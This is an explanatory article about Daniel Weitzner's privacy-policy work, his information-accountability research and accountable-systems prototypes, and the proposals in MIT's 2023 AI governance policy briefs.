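# Daniel Weitzner on AI Accountability and MIT's 2023 AI Policy Briefs

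## Who is Daniel Weitzner, and what did he do in internet policy?

Daniel J. Weitzner is an American specialist in internet policy. He is the founding director of the Internet Policy Research Initiative (IPRI) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in 2011 and 2012 he was the White House's deputy chief technology officer for internet policy. Much of his government work rested on the idea that companies, advocates, experts and officials should negotiate detailed rules for the internet together, in talks hosted by the government. His research centers on information accountability, the principle that it should be possible to find out how information has been used and to identify improper use. Both ideas are relevant to governing artificial intelligence, the subject of a set of policy briefs by other authors that MIT published in 2023.

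Weitzner studied philosophy at Swarthmore College and law in Buffalo, and he worked in advocacy before he came to MIT. He was deputy policy director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, and a founder and deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which works on similar issues. MIT LIDS's official biography, *Daniel Weitzner*, credits him with contributing to the Supreme Court fight over free expression online and to laws that protect email and web browsing from government surveillance. He joined MIT in 1998, according to Lawfare's *Daniel J. Weitzner*. He was also Technology and Society director of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, according to Ethyca's *Daniel Weitzner*. Ethyca is a privacy-software company, and Weitzner sits on its board.

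He served on Barack Obama's transition team and then became associate administrator for policy at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications. In December 2010 he told consumer advocates, in *Remarks of Associate Administrator Daniel Weitzner at the Consumer Watchdog Policy Conference* (2010), that the administration "came into office with a commitment to privacy protection." He later took the White House post.

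At MIT, Weitzner holds a senior research chair in the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and teaches internet public policy to electrical engineering and computer science students. The Hewlett Foundation funded IPRI, whose purpose is to apply technical research to policy questions. The Berkman Klein Center's *Daniel Weitzner* lists privacy, cybersecurity, surveillance, network management and trustworthy AI among IPRI's subjects.

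MIT CSAIL's *Daniel Weitzner* makes the largest claim about his time in government, saying he "was responsible for" the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012 and a set of internet policy principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy market economies. The privacy bill of rights was a collective work. NTIA's *White House Unveils New Comprehensive Privacy Blueprint* (2012) traces it to a review by a Commerce Department task force, whose earlier paper had drawn comments from more than 100 outside parties. It seems fairest to describe Weitzner as the official who led the project, not as its sole author.

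### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

On February 23, 2012, the administration published the bill of rights in a longer White House report, *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World*. The bill addressed a gap in federal privacy law, which covered particular fields such as health care, education, credit reporting and children's websites but left much of the personal data used on the internet without a comprehensive statute. The administration wanted to keep the existing laws and set common minimum protections for everything else. It restated the Fair Information Practice Principles as seven rights. The US government had first set out these principles in 1973, and they underlie privacy law in many countries.

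| Principle | What it asks of a company |
|---|---|
| Individual control | Give people clear choices about what personal data it collects and how it uses them, and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give |
| Transparency | Explain in plain language what it collects, why, when it will delete the data and with whom it may share them |
| Respect for context | Use and disclose data only in ways that fit the setting in which people provided them |
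| Security | Assess the risks and keep reasonable safeguards |
| Access and accuracy | Let people see and correct their data, to a degree that depends on how sensitive the data are and what harm an error could do |
| Focused collection | Collect only what its purposes require, then delete the data or strip out identities |
| Accountability | Train staff, check its own compliance, bind recipients of data by contract and answer to consumers and enforcement agencies |

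Respect for context departs furthest from the older principles, which required a company to state its purposes at the time of collection and then stick to them. The 2012 version sets a standard for the purposes themselves and allows new ones. In the report's example, a mobile game collects a phone's unique identifier so that a player can save a game and resume it later, which fits what the player expects. If the company passes the identifier to advertisers, it should notify players and let them prevent it.

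The accountability principle is closest to Weitzner's own research. When one company transfers data to another, the White House report focuses less on the transfer itself than on whether the recipient uses the data in a way that conflicts with the context in which it was collected. The report is less strict about verification. Companies should conduct full audits "where appropriate," and a self-assessment may be enough.

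The bill of rights had no legal force. The administration planned to give it some through a multistakeholder process, in which companies, civil society, experts and government negotiate a common set of rules. NTIA would call open meetings about a particular market. The participants would set their own procedures and try to agree on a code of conduct that turned the seven principles into specific practices. NTIA could help them compromise but would not substitute its own judgment, and the process would not produce a federal regulation. Each company would then decide whether to adopt the code. The code would bind any company that publicly adopted it, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal enforcer of consumer privacy, can act against unfair or deceptive practices and treats a broken privacy promise as one. Adopting a later revision would also be voluntary.

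The administration said that, even without a new law, signing a code would build consumer trust and the FTC would look favorably on a company's adherence in any related investigation. A stronger incentive depended on Congress, which the administration asked to pass a statute making the seven principles binding and letting the FTC and state attorneys general enforce them directly. The FTC would then review codes, within perhaps 180 days, and companies that followed an approved code would get a "safe harbor," meaning the FTC would not enforce the general statute against them. A company that refused every code would still have to obey the statute, but if Congress didn't pass it, refusing would bring no new legal consequences. The administration said it would convene talks on the codes whether or not Congress acted.

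The White House report supported this approach by pointing to the internet's own institutions. It argued that standards bodies such as W3C often make significant progress on a problem within months, while regulators and treaty organizations take years. These bodies draw on technical expertise and do not depend on one central authority. In the same passage, the report cited the OECD principles, which ministers and officials had issued as a communiqué in June 2011. The administration presented American support for the principles as part of the same commitment to an open and decentralized internet.

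### What followed

Congress did not enact the bill of rights. The White House circulated a draft bill on February 27, 2015, three years after the report. An internet industry group and privacy advocates both attacked it, for different reasons, according to Consumer Watchdog's *White House Privacy Bill Of Rights Gets Mixed Reviews*. A New York Times editorial, *No bill at all would have been better than this one* (2015), called the draft "riddled with loopholes" and objected that it would let companies create their own codes of conduct. A year later, Singer reported in *Federal Efforts In Data Privacy Move Slowly* that the effort had given consumers few new controls over their data. Congress was still debating drafts of a baseline privacy law in 2019, according to Brookings' *Breaking down proposals for privacy legislation*.

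NTIA began the negotiations with mobile apps, and chose the narrow question of how an app should tell its users what it does with their data. According to NTIA's official record, *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the group first met on July 12, 2012, and agreed on July 25, 2013 to stop drafting and start testing.

The text they froze, NTIA's *Short Form Notice Code of Conduct to Promote Transparency* (2013), calls for apps to show a short notice, on a single screen where practicable. The notice states which of eight kinds of data the app collects, including location, contacts, browsing history and health information, and whether it shares user-specific data with any of eight kinds of outside party, such as advertising networks, data resellers and government bodies. Under broad exceptions, an app need not mention data that it collects or shares to "maintain, improve or analyze" how it works,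 or data that it promptly de-identifies. The code encourages developers to show the notice before installation but does not require it, and it does not limit what an app may collect. It implements the transparency principle but mostly does not address the other six.

The app developers' association counted both telecom companies (AT&T and Verizon) and advocacy groups (the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), EFF and CDT) among the code's supporters, according to *NTIA Process Yields Privacy Code Seen As Unfinished Product*, a trade-press report reposted by Consumer Watchdog. The advertising industry withheld its support, and a lawyer for its digital alliance said the text was "not a finished consensus product." The Consumer Federation of America opposed the code. Its most concrete complaint was that an app could share data with an advertising network or social network in the same corporate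 family without disclosing it, which would mislead users who read the notice. It also said that several people from the same company had been able to vote at the final meeting. Consumer Watchdog, whose conference Weitzner had addressed in 2010, said companies could claim to support the notices and then ignore them. This objection has some force because the FTC can enforce the code only against companies that commit to it.

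Facial recognition was the second subject, and there the talks broke down. NTIA set out in December 2013 to produce a voluntary but enforceable code for commercial uses. In June 2015, after 16 months of meetings, nine privacy advocates withdrew together. Their joint statement, which EFF (2015) published, says that industry participants could not agree on "any concrete scenario" in which a company should need a person's permission before using the technology. The advocates had tried what they took to be the easiest case, a company that someone has never heard of identifying that person by name on a public street, and had failed to get agreement even on that. Illinois and Texas already required consent for commercial face recognition, as EFF pointed out. EFF and CDT, the two organizations where Weitzner had made his early career, were both among those that left. (EFF's quarrel was evidently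 not with him. It gave him its Pioneer Award the following year.)

The remaining participants reached consensus on June 15, 2016, according to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* page on facial recognition, but they agreed on recommendations instead of a code. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* mostly lists what companies "are encouraged to" do. It excludes security uses such as catching shoplifters, and it doesn't recommend that companies ask for consent before enrolling someone's face. It does recommend giving people a chance to control the sharing of their facial data, but only with unaffiliated parties that do not already hold the data. Even if a company promised to follow all the recommendations, the FTC would have very little to enforce.

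The third set of talks, on drones, went better. NTIA announced in *Finding Common Ground on UAS* (2016) that companies, news organizations and privacy advocates had agreed on voluntary practices: telling people when a drone is collecting data about them, limiting the use and sharing of identifying data, and keeping the data secure. Amazon and CDT backed the result, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multi-Stakeholder Group Finalizes Agreement on Best Practices for Drone Use* called it "a great boost for self-regulation." But days later, the ACLU, EFF and the digital-rights group Access Now used the ACLU's *Letter from Privacy Groups to Participants in the NTIA Multi-Stakeholder Process* (2016) to ask for changes.

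### The argument over negotiated codes

Defenders of the method argue that legislation can lag behind technology. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) gives the example of a European law that required websites to get consent before using cookies, the small files that let a site recognize a returning browser. By the time the law passed, companies had begun to replace cookies with other ways of tracking people. Negotiators who know the technology can in principle write more practical rules and revise them sooner, and companies may be more willing to follow rules they helped write. Defenders also value the discussions themselves. After the facial-recognition talks ended, an Interactive Advertising Bureau executive said in Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices* that 28 months of discussion had left the industry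 better informed about what consumers expect.

The critics' main argument is that companies have no reason to accept anything that might constrain their present or future business. Susan Grant made this argument for the Consumer Federation of America in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015), calling the process "inherently flawed." If she is right, better chairmanship or clearer voting rules would not have saved the talks. U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016) added that commercial interests had dominated the meetings and concluded that privacy needs legislation.

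The evidence is poor that the method is fast, which was supposed to be its great advantage. A year of work on the simplest topic produced a draft for testing. W3C, which the White House had cited as a model, did no better with "Do Not Track," a proposed standard to let web users refuse tracking. Tene and Hughes, who interviewed participants, found that after more than two years the group had still not defined "tracking." They do not conclude that every such process must fail, and they think W3C, a body of engineers, was badly suited to a political dispute. Slowness alone is not enough reason to reject negotiation, since Congress produced nothing in the same years.

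The White House report says that technical standards bodies succeed partly because their participants share an interest in a common solution, which better explains the mixed record. Everyone who builds for the web gains from a standard that works, but a rule requiring consent for facial recognition restrains companies for the benefit of the public. The app and drone talks got further, and they required less of companies, mainly disclosure and care in handling data.

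Defenders can fairly reply that nobody tried the 2012 plan as designed, because the statute that was meant to supply the pressure never passed. There is a little evidence that such pressure works. Alvaro Bedoya, a Georgetown privacy scholar who joined the walkout, said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that most leading companies already left facial recognition off until a customer turned it on. He attributed this to state laws and good business sense. He also said the trade associations representing those companies in the talks had taken a weaker position than their own members.

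## What does Weitzner mean by accountability, and how can software support it?

Weitzner sets out the idea most fully in *Information Accountability* (2008), written with five computer scientists: Harold Abelson, Tim Berners-Lee (the inventor of the web), Joan Feigenbaum, James Hendler and Gerald Jay Sussman. The paper calls for systems that trace improper use of data and help people hold someone responsible for it. Its rules apply to how data are used, whether or not the data were ever secret.

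"Information Accountability" (2008) contrasts this with access control, which protects information by limiting in advance who can obtain it. Computer scientists had long treated privacy and access control as nearly the same problem. In a classic 1967 definition, Alan Westin defined privacy as deciding how information about oneself "is communicated to others." The 2008 paper keeps most of his wording but replaces communication with lawful and appropriate use.

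### Why access control is not enough

Access control achieves little on the web because it protects only one copy of the data, and people may be able to find the same facts on another site or infer them from other public information. Asking for consent also has limits. A W3C system from the early years of online shopping could in principle let people decide on every request for their data, but the authors think the number of choices would overwhelm anyone, especially if people had to anticipate every later use by every later recipient.

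Access control also doesn't stop people who have a right to see data from misusing it. The MIT researchers' project report to the National Science Foundation, which Grantome reproduces, gives the example of a hospital, where many staff might need a patient's records in an emergency but are allowed to use them only for treatment.

The main example in the 2008 paper is Alice, a mother whose three-year-old has a severe chronic illness. She buys books about it, searches the web and joins online support groups for parents. An employer then rejects her for a job, and she suspects that a background check marked her as likely to bring high family health costs. "Information Accountability" argues that the actual harm came from the employer's decision, not from any broken promise of confidentiality by the bookseller or the chat service. Alice may want people to know about her interest in the illness,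 and if she has to hide it to protect herself, she loses some of her freedom to associate with other parents.

In a talk that shares the paper's title, Weitzner (2007) argued that the approach at the time was strict about what data organizations collect and loose about how they use it, and that the reverse would be better. The 2012 privacy bill of rights kept a principle of focused collection, so it did not go that far. Weitzner's version carries more risk because an organization that collects freely will still have the data if the rules on use turn out to be weak.

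"Information Accountability" takes its legal model from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs US credit bureaus. The act lets bureaus analyze large amounts of data to produce credit scores, but the results can be used only for credit and employment decisions, not for marketing. Consumers can see their files and demand corrections. A lender or employer who decides against someone must cite the specific data in the report that justifies the decision. The paper describes the act as a success over nearly 40 years and a very large set of data. The precedent is encouraging, but credit reporting is an easier case than the web. Credit bureaus are large companies that regulators can find, and a borrower who is denied a loan knows that someone has probably looked at a credit report, while Alice only suspects that someone looked at information about her.

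### Enforcement after the fact

The authors say their approach is closer than access control to the way law normally works. Most laws do not make violations impossible. People usually comply because they know the rules, often find compliance easier than violation, and expect consequences if they break them. When someone does break a rule, an authority reviews the records and judges what happened. Computer security is unusual in trying to rule out violations from the start. Weitzner, Abelson and McGuinness (2006), in *Transparent Accountable Data Mining*, made the point by asking their audience how many of them follow most laws and how many have read all the laws that apply to them.

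Prevention can also do damage when the rules need exceptions. *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, a 2011 paper by Feigenbaum, Hendler, Weitzner and colleagues, describes a doctor who needs the records of another practice's patient in an emergency. Under the paper's proposal, the doctor would present her medical ID and a short description of the emergency, and get temporary access. Auditors would check the log later, and the threat of legal and professional penalties would discourage abuse.

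The 2011 paper also presents a formal definition of accountability based on punishment, by co-authors Feigenbaum, Aaron Jaggard and Rebecca Wright. People are accountable under a policy if, whenever they violate it, there is some chance that they are, or could be, punished. Punishment means ending up worse off than they would have been without the violation and everything it caused.

Suppose Bob steals a rare book, sells it for $5,000 and then wins $10,000 in a lottery. The lottery win is unrelated to the theft, so the right comparison is with a Bob who won the lottery but never stole the book. A fine must exceed the $5,000 he gained. It must also result from the theft, so a $25,000 fine that he paid whenever another customer bought a book would not count.

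By this definition, even a perfect log doesn't make anyone accountable unless violations have consequences. Accountability also has to deter people in practice. The National Science Foundation project's key hypothesis was that people are more likely to follow rules if they believe others will notice violations. The project's final report describes the team's software but gives no result for that hypothesis.

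### How an accountable system works

MIT's Decentralized Information Group, which Weitzner co-founded, built software for this kind of enforcement. First, someone writes the relevant rule in AIR (Accountability in RDF), the group's language for putting rules in a form that a computer can process. RDF is a web standard that expresses facts as three-part statements, such as "this transfer / complies with / the Privacy Act." An AIR rule has a pattern and an action. When the facts match the pattern, the software either adds a conclusion or moves on to another rule nested inside the first.

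Each organization keeps a log of what it does with data. The log resembles an ordinary record of database transactions but also includes where the data came from, how people used it and which rules apply. Weitzner (2007), in *Beyond Secrecy*, expected cryptography to be used mainly to stop anyone from altering the log, and less to keep the data secret.

A program called a reasoner then compares the log with the rules. It records the facts and rules behind every conclusion, so it can show how each was reached. The group found that complete logical proofs contained too much for most people to read, so it extracted the relevant steps and added a special view for lawyers.

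In *Architecture of Accountable Systems*, Weitzner (2008) demonstrated all this with an invented tuberculosis investigation. A man in a coma has a drug-resistant strain, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) needs to find people he may have infected. A phone company, XPhone, gives the CDC his records and those of people he called, including Bob Same. According to MIT CSAIL's *TAMI Scenario 9 Storyline* (2008), the CDC's use of the records is lawful because it acts "under statutory authority." XPhone logs the transfer and the reason for it.

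Later, Bob calls XPhone to arrange a repair for his phone. The customer service operator sees that the CDC obtained his records, infers that he must have a contagious disease and refuses to schedule a visit, using the same records for a forbidden purpose.

The rule comes from a Massachusetts provision against disability discrimination. The reasoner looks in the log for a refusal that includes a reason. It then checks that the request was for something that would benefit the requester, that the requester is in Massachusetts, and that the reason counts as health information. If all three are true, it marks the refusal as non-compliant. The explanation, shown on a slide in *AIR Policy Language* (Kagal, 2008), reads "Denial of service based on health information."

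Access control would probably not have helped Bob. An operator who schedules repairs needs to open customers' files, and XPhone never received any medical information about him. The operator inferred it from a health agency's request for his records.

### The police and intelligence prototype

The group's most developed test concerned fusion centers, where US state and federal agencies work together on terrorism, crime and emergencies. Waterman and Wang built a prototype at MIT and described it in *Prototyping Fusion Center Information Sharing* (2011). Weitzner was a contact for the project but not an author of the paper. A user chooses a sender, a recipient and a document, and the software finds the applicable policy and reports whether the transfer would comply. The documents were three memos that requested information about a possible criminal suspect or replied to the request. The rules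 included criminal-records laws from Maryland and Massachusetts.

The prototype gave correct results in all six planned scenarios and in others that the researchers made by recombining their parts. In one case, a faulty tag hid the recipient's job at a criminal justice agency. The software then applied a later part of the law and correctly found that he could receive whatever any member of the public could. A check took 10 to 60 seconds with 35 rules and 58 facts about the people and the document. That was fast enough for fusion centers, which produce few reports a day, but far too slow for screening travelers at a border.

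These results show that the method can work on real statutes, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work in practice. The scenarios were hypothetical, and Waterman and Wang say the verdicts are reliable only if someone has encoded the rules correctly. The prototype also works partly as access control, since it can check a transfer before anyone makes it.

Analysts who saw a demonstration asked to start using part of the system immediately. One supervisor worried that managers could use it to monitor whether individual analysts knew and followed the rules, but still thought it would help with another state's laws.

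Other members of the group applied the idea to the web. *Accountable systems* (2014), an MIT doctoral thesis, presents a version of the web's basic communication protocol that tracks how people use information.

### Logs and secrecy

The supervisor's worry applies more generally, because a log detailed enough to prove compliance can itself invade privacy. Feigenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody wants a record of every mouse click, but that it is unclear how to prove compliance without one. Weitzner used the tuberculosis example to argue for logging, but it shows the same problem. The operator learned about Bob's possible illness from XPhone's record of what it had sent to the CDC, which is the kind of record an accountable system requires.

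Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, offer a partial solution. Weitzner was one of the five authors. They studied court orders that require technology companies to give police data about their users. Courts often seal these orders and forbid companies to discuss them, so that suspects don't find out, and then forget to unseal them. Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts, and voluntary reports by companies are among the few public sources on the scale of the practice. A federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, had proposed publishing a cover sheet with basic facts about each order. The authors designed a cryptographic system that could reveal less about each case and prove more:

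1. When a judge issues an order, she posts a "commitment" to it on a public ledger that nobody can edit. The commitment is a string of characters that hides the order but prevents her from changing its text later. She also posts the date when the seal expires, so the public knows when to ask for the document.
2. When the police send the order to a company, they post a commitment to their request. They add a zero-knowledge argument, a proof that the request matches a judge's order without revealing what either document contains.
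3. The company checks the judge's signature, supplies the data and posts a commitment and proof of its own.
4. At intervals, the courts calculate national statistics without showing one another their figures. Each judge splits a figure into 12 coded shares and sends one to each federal circuit court of appeals. The circuit courts' servers then compute the total together, and the individual figures stay secret as long as at least one server remains uncompromised.

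The researchers tested the system on random data, with a single computer simulating all the courts. It added up figures from 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds once the circuit courts had their shares. When all the judges took part equally, without the circuit courts doing most of the computation, 300 judges needed nearly eight minutes. More complicated questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders for Google data, took tens of minutes in the larger tests. Creating a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one took at most about a third of a second. These speeds seem adequate, since companies publish their figures only twice a year and the paperwork for an order often takes hours or days. But a test on one computer doesn't include the delays and failures of a real network of courthouses.

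The implemented proofs are narrow. They can show that the email address in a police request matches the one a judge approved, but not that the judge was right to approve it.

The paper also acknowledges that no technology can guarantee that a log matches what people actually did. If either the police or the company lies on the ledger, the other may notice and tell the judge. If the two collude, they can post nothing. The paper's last safeguard is the trial judge, who should check the ledger when prosecutors use the data as evidence, but a lot of surveillance may never lead to a trial. According to MIT CSAIL (2018), Smith welcomed the work and hoped that courts would eventually adopt it, but called it a "proof of concept".

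### Irreversible harm and vague laws

Some harms happen before anyone can enforce a rule. In *Beyond Secrecy*, Weitzner gives an example from Berkeley, where a computer vision experiment recorded Iranian students protesting against human rights violations in Iran. The researchers put the images online, which endangered the students' relatives in Iran. They took the images down once they understood the risk, but by then the Iranian government could have seen them, and no US penalty would have deterred that government. Weitzner concludes that access control remains vital for sensitive data and for anonymity, and an MIT CSAIL overview from 2013 also calls accountability a complement to access control, not an alternative. That is a large concession, since it's hard to know in advance which data will be dangerous.

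Many laws are also too vague to encode. The Massachusetts provision protects an "otherwise qualified" person from exclusion "solely by reason of his handicap." The encoded rule tests neither condition, nor whether Bob, who may be healthy, has a handicap in the legal sense. It would flag any refusal for a health-related reason, including a short delay on medical advice to protect the technician. Feigenbaum and colleagues also cite two other researchers, Sloan and Warner, who object that people do not yet agree on norms for online privacy and that organizations have too little incentive to maintain accountable systems.

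Feigenbaum and Weitzner have since used a distinction from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin to address the problem of vague laws. A legal rule gives a definite answer for a given set of facts. For example, if someone dies without a will, the estate goes to the spouse and any surviving children. A principle, such as the idea that people should not profit from their own fraud, expresses a value that courts must consider but does not settle every case. Computers handle rules well but struggle with principles. Copy-protection software can block copying, but it can't allow fair use, such as quotation in a critical review, without also making other copying possible.

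They recommend that lawmakers replace principles with clear rules where possible. Their example is police access to phone location data, which US courts had mostly been deciding under a 1994 law written to protect email and web-browsing logs. They also want engineers to build systems that show how surveillance and similar practices really work, so that the public can debate the principles with facts. They accept that some cases will always need human judgment. This seems right, but it means the software would do less than the tuberculosis demonstration suggested, because in hard cases it can only supply evidence for a person to weigh.

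### From data logs to AI

Frankle and colleagues say that accountability systems for cloud computing and health care typically follow the practical blueprint in the 2008 paper, in which remote computers log their actions and an auditor can examine the logs. The same approach would suit AI systems. An organization would record which version of a model it used, what data the model received, what the model produced and what people did with the result. Auditors of the kind that MIT's 2023 framework brief proposed could then examine these records.

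But such a log shows what a model did, not why. The reasoner in the tuberculosis example could flag the refusal only because the log listed health information as the reason. If the operator had written that no technician was available, the reasoner would not have flagged it. With an AI system, there may be no reason to record. Suppose Alice's employer had used a model to rank applicants. The log could prove that the model received her browsing history and gave her a low score, but not that the history lowered the score. To find out whether it did, an auditor would have to experiment on the model, for example by running it again without the browsing history.

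## What did MIT's 2023 AI policy briefs propose, and was Weitzner involved?

Weitzner did not write any of MIT's AI policy briefs, and the public record shows no other role for him in them. The main brief, *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (2023), is by Dan Huttenlocher, dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, Asu Ozdaglar, its deputy dean, and David Goldston, director of the university's Washington office. It credits the guidance of an ad hoc committee, and Weitzner is not among the thirteen members it names. They include the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, several computer scientists, and Luis Videgaray, a former foreign minister of Mexico.

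The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's official list, *AI Policy Briefs*, credits all four companion briefs to people other than Weitzner. The university's announcement, *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI*, published by MIT EECS, doesn't name him either. Weitzner directs the MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative, whose AI policy page lists a 2019 conference, an essay he wrote that year and a set of 2025 recommendations, but not these briefs. He may have discussed the drafts with colleagues, but no evidence supports crediting him with their proposals. The closest documented connection is Harold Abelson, who co-wrote both "Information Accountability" and the brief on schools.

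The three authors circulated a draft on September 26, 2023, and dated the published version November 28. Brown counted four briefs at that release in *MIT experts recommend policies for safe, effective use of AI*. The schools brief followed in July 2024.

### Starting from existing law

Huttenlocher and colleagues want the government to start with existing laws. If the law regulates an activity when people do it without AI, the same standards should apply when they use AI. Their examples are health care, law, hiring and finance, along with government decisions in matters such as policing and bail. MIT EECS notes that impersonating a doctor is already illegal, and says an AI system that prescribed drugs while posing as a doctor should be treated as breaking the same law.

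The argument for this approach is that society has usually regulated the activities it considers most dangerous, so existing law already covers many high-risk uses of AI. The approach also stops companies from using AI to get around the rules. It is harder to apply to laws that depend on intent, as fraud laws usually do. The authors note that AI has no intentions, though the people who develop and use it may, but they don't resolve the problem. They also accept that some uses of AI may deserve stricter standards than those applied to people, because AI can find patterns that people can't.

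The agency that enforces a rule on human conduct would also enforce it when AI is involved. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would keep its authority over AI that helps diagnose disease. Agencies might, however, need to develop some expertise in AI.

Providers would have to state a system's intended purposes before anyone puts it into use, so that regulators know which rules apply. Agencies could define what counts as an adequate statement, or courts could decide case by case. The authors think relying on courts might allow more flexibility as AI changes, but only if customers know enough to make demands of providers and can enforce the contracts they negotiate.

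The framework would define AI by what it does, as "any technology for making decisions or recommendations, or for generating content." It avoids terms such as "large language model" because these may soon be obsolete. The broader definition should last longer, but it would arguably cover even a spreadsheet that scores loan applicants. That matters little where the law already governs lending, but having to file a statement of purpose for every such spreadsheet would be a real burden.

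Audits would check whether a system performs as its provider claims. An auditor would first need to specify the audit's goal, such as finding out whether the results are biased, and what data to use. The government could require audits for higher-risk uses. Alternatively, customers could demand them, and courts could treat a provider more severely if its system failed and nobody had audited it properly. The framework brief doesn't choose between these routes.

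It does explain why a single audit may not be enough. An audit before release can catch a problem before it hurts anyone, but the people who later apply for a job may differ from the candidates in the test data. An audit after release uses real applicants, but the auditor may need confidential records. Either kind is easy to manipulate to hide a problem or invent one, so the authors want public standards for conducting audits.

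### Who is responsible when a hiring tool fails?

Many AI products are stacks of AI systems built on one another. The example in the framework brief is a hiring system that runs on a general-purpose model such as GPT-4. Huttenlocher and colleagues give primary responsibility to the provider of the complete hiring system and to the employer that uses it. The company behind the general-purpose model may share responsibility if its model does not perform as promised.

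If the hiring tool illegally rejects older applicants, the employer can't avoid age-discrimination law by blaming the software, and the tool's provider is responsible for the product it sold. The model company might also be liable if the provider had asked how the model would handle résumés and obtained an enforceable guarantee that it would not penalize age. Each part could also work well alone but fail in combination, so the authors recommend auditing the whole stack.

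The weak point of the framework brief's plan is its reliance on guarantees from model developers. *Large Language Models*, a companion brief by Kim, Andreas and Hadfield-Menell (2023), observes that developers of general models make "few or no promises" about them. If a model company becomes liable mainly by breaking a promise, it has a good reason not to make one, and a small hiring-software firm has little power to insist. The framework brief acknowledges that its plan requires a legal environment in which customers can demand and enforce guarantees, but it doesn't describe how to create that environment.

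Sometimes the user is to blame. The authors call it a "fork in the toaster" situation when someone uses a system in a clearly irresponsible or unintended way. They think a good legal regime should make such cases easy to identify, which requires providers to explain the proper uses and install the best available guardrails against others. The public must also understand the technology. We can blame someone for putting a fork in a toaster only because people generally know what toasters are and that electricity is dangerous. What a reasonable user should know about AI will change over time.

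In most cases, the provider would be responsible by default. To avoid responsibility, it would have to show that the user should have known the use was irresponsible, and that the provider could not have foreseen or prevented it. Taken literally, this test would make a toaster company liable when someone sticks a fork in a toaster, since the company can easily foresee that. Clear instructions and good guardrails are probably meant to be enough, which is closer to the briefs' proposal for general-purpose AI.

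### General-purpose AI

A company that releases a chatbot can't list everything people will do with it. Huttenlocher and colleagues suggest that the government could instead ask about particular uses, such as whether the company intends the chatbot to give medical advice, and could require guardrails against unintended uses. Courts or legislatures could impose heavier liability for harm that a provider could reasonably have foreseen but neither blocked nor adequately warned about, and pages of small print would not count as a warning.

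Providers might also have to monitor how people use their systems after release, as drug companies often have to track the effects of their medicines. This would be especially important for systems that acquire new abilities while in use. The government could specify which problems providers must look for, report and fix, and could require a pilot before wide release. The authors present these measures only as options, but they say the government should require companies to mark AI-generated images with both a visible label and a signal, such as a watermark, that software can detect. They single out realistic fakes and mass surveillance as areas where the law may have to go beyond the rules that apply to people, because AI makes both much easier.

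Developers of open-source models would have to follow the same practices as commercial developers. That is harder to enforce, because anyone who downloads a model may be able to remove its guardrails. A company that builds a service on an open-source model would be responsible for how the model behaves.

### A narrow new agency

The authors would consider a new federal agency only for problems that fall outside existing regulators' fields and that audits can't handle. They want its scope to be "as narrow as possible." Its technical staff could also advise other agencies. An existing agency could do the job instead if it is already a regulator, has enough prestige to attract experts, and is free of political controversies that would complicate the work.

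Two models in the briefs come from financial regulation. The first is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created to oversee the auditors of public companies. A similar body would set standards for AI audits. Another suggestion is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, could set them. The second model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under federal supervision. A similar body for AI could develop detailed standards and oversee how companies apply them. Huttenlocher told MIT EECS that this would not mean "handing over the keys to the store," because the government would charter and oversee the organization.

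The privacy codes that NTIA convened after 2012 also relied on industry to help write its own rules, and companies could decline to adopt them. Brokerage firms generally have to join FINRA to deal with the public. The framework brief doesn't specify whether AI companies would have to join the equivalent body. If they could stay out, that body would probably have the same weakness as the privacy codes.

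### The companion briefs

Kim and colleagues propose different rules for language models depending on how general a model is and whether its developer keeps it in-house, hosts it for others to use online, or lets people download it.

| | In-house | Hosted | Downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Disclose its use | Monitor and disclose uses, install guardrails, audit | Assess risks before release, document training data and tests, disclose risks and unsuitable uses |
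| Specialized | Follow the rules of the field, support outside audits | Follow the rules of the field, support outside audits, install guardrails | Follow the rules of the field, assess risks before release, document training data and intended uses |

The reasoning is mostly that the developer of a hosted model can watch how people use it and update it, but loses most of that control once people download a copy. The brief's table requires risk assessments only for downloadable models, although its summary recommends them for every kind of release. The broader recommendation seems more sensible, since a hosted model can do plenty of harm before anyone fixes it.

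Anyone who uses a general model in a regulated field with little modification would be responsible for using it legally. The law should also specify when that user can recover damages from the model's provider. The government could tighten standards on a schedule announced years ahead, as it did with backup cameras in cars, or offer lighter oversight to companies that adopt safety measures voluntarily. The authors expect a mix of the two approaches to work best. They also want more investment in techniques that were still unreliable in 2023, including watermarks that survive editing and ways to remove a piece of information from a model completely.

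In *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023) argue that companies are mostly developing AI to replace workers, when it could help people without college degrees do more expert work. An electrician, for example, could use it to diagnose a rare fault. They also argue that automating well-paid office jobs would not reduce inequality, because the displaced professionals would compete for lower-paid jobs and push those wages down too.

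They recommend five federal policies:

- equal tax rates on employing people and on owning equipment or algorithms
- limits on workplace surveillance
- more money for research on AI that complements workers
- a center of AI expertise inside the government
- advice from that center on which tools public schools and health programs should adopt

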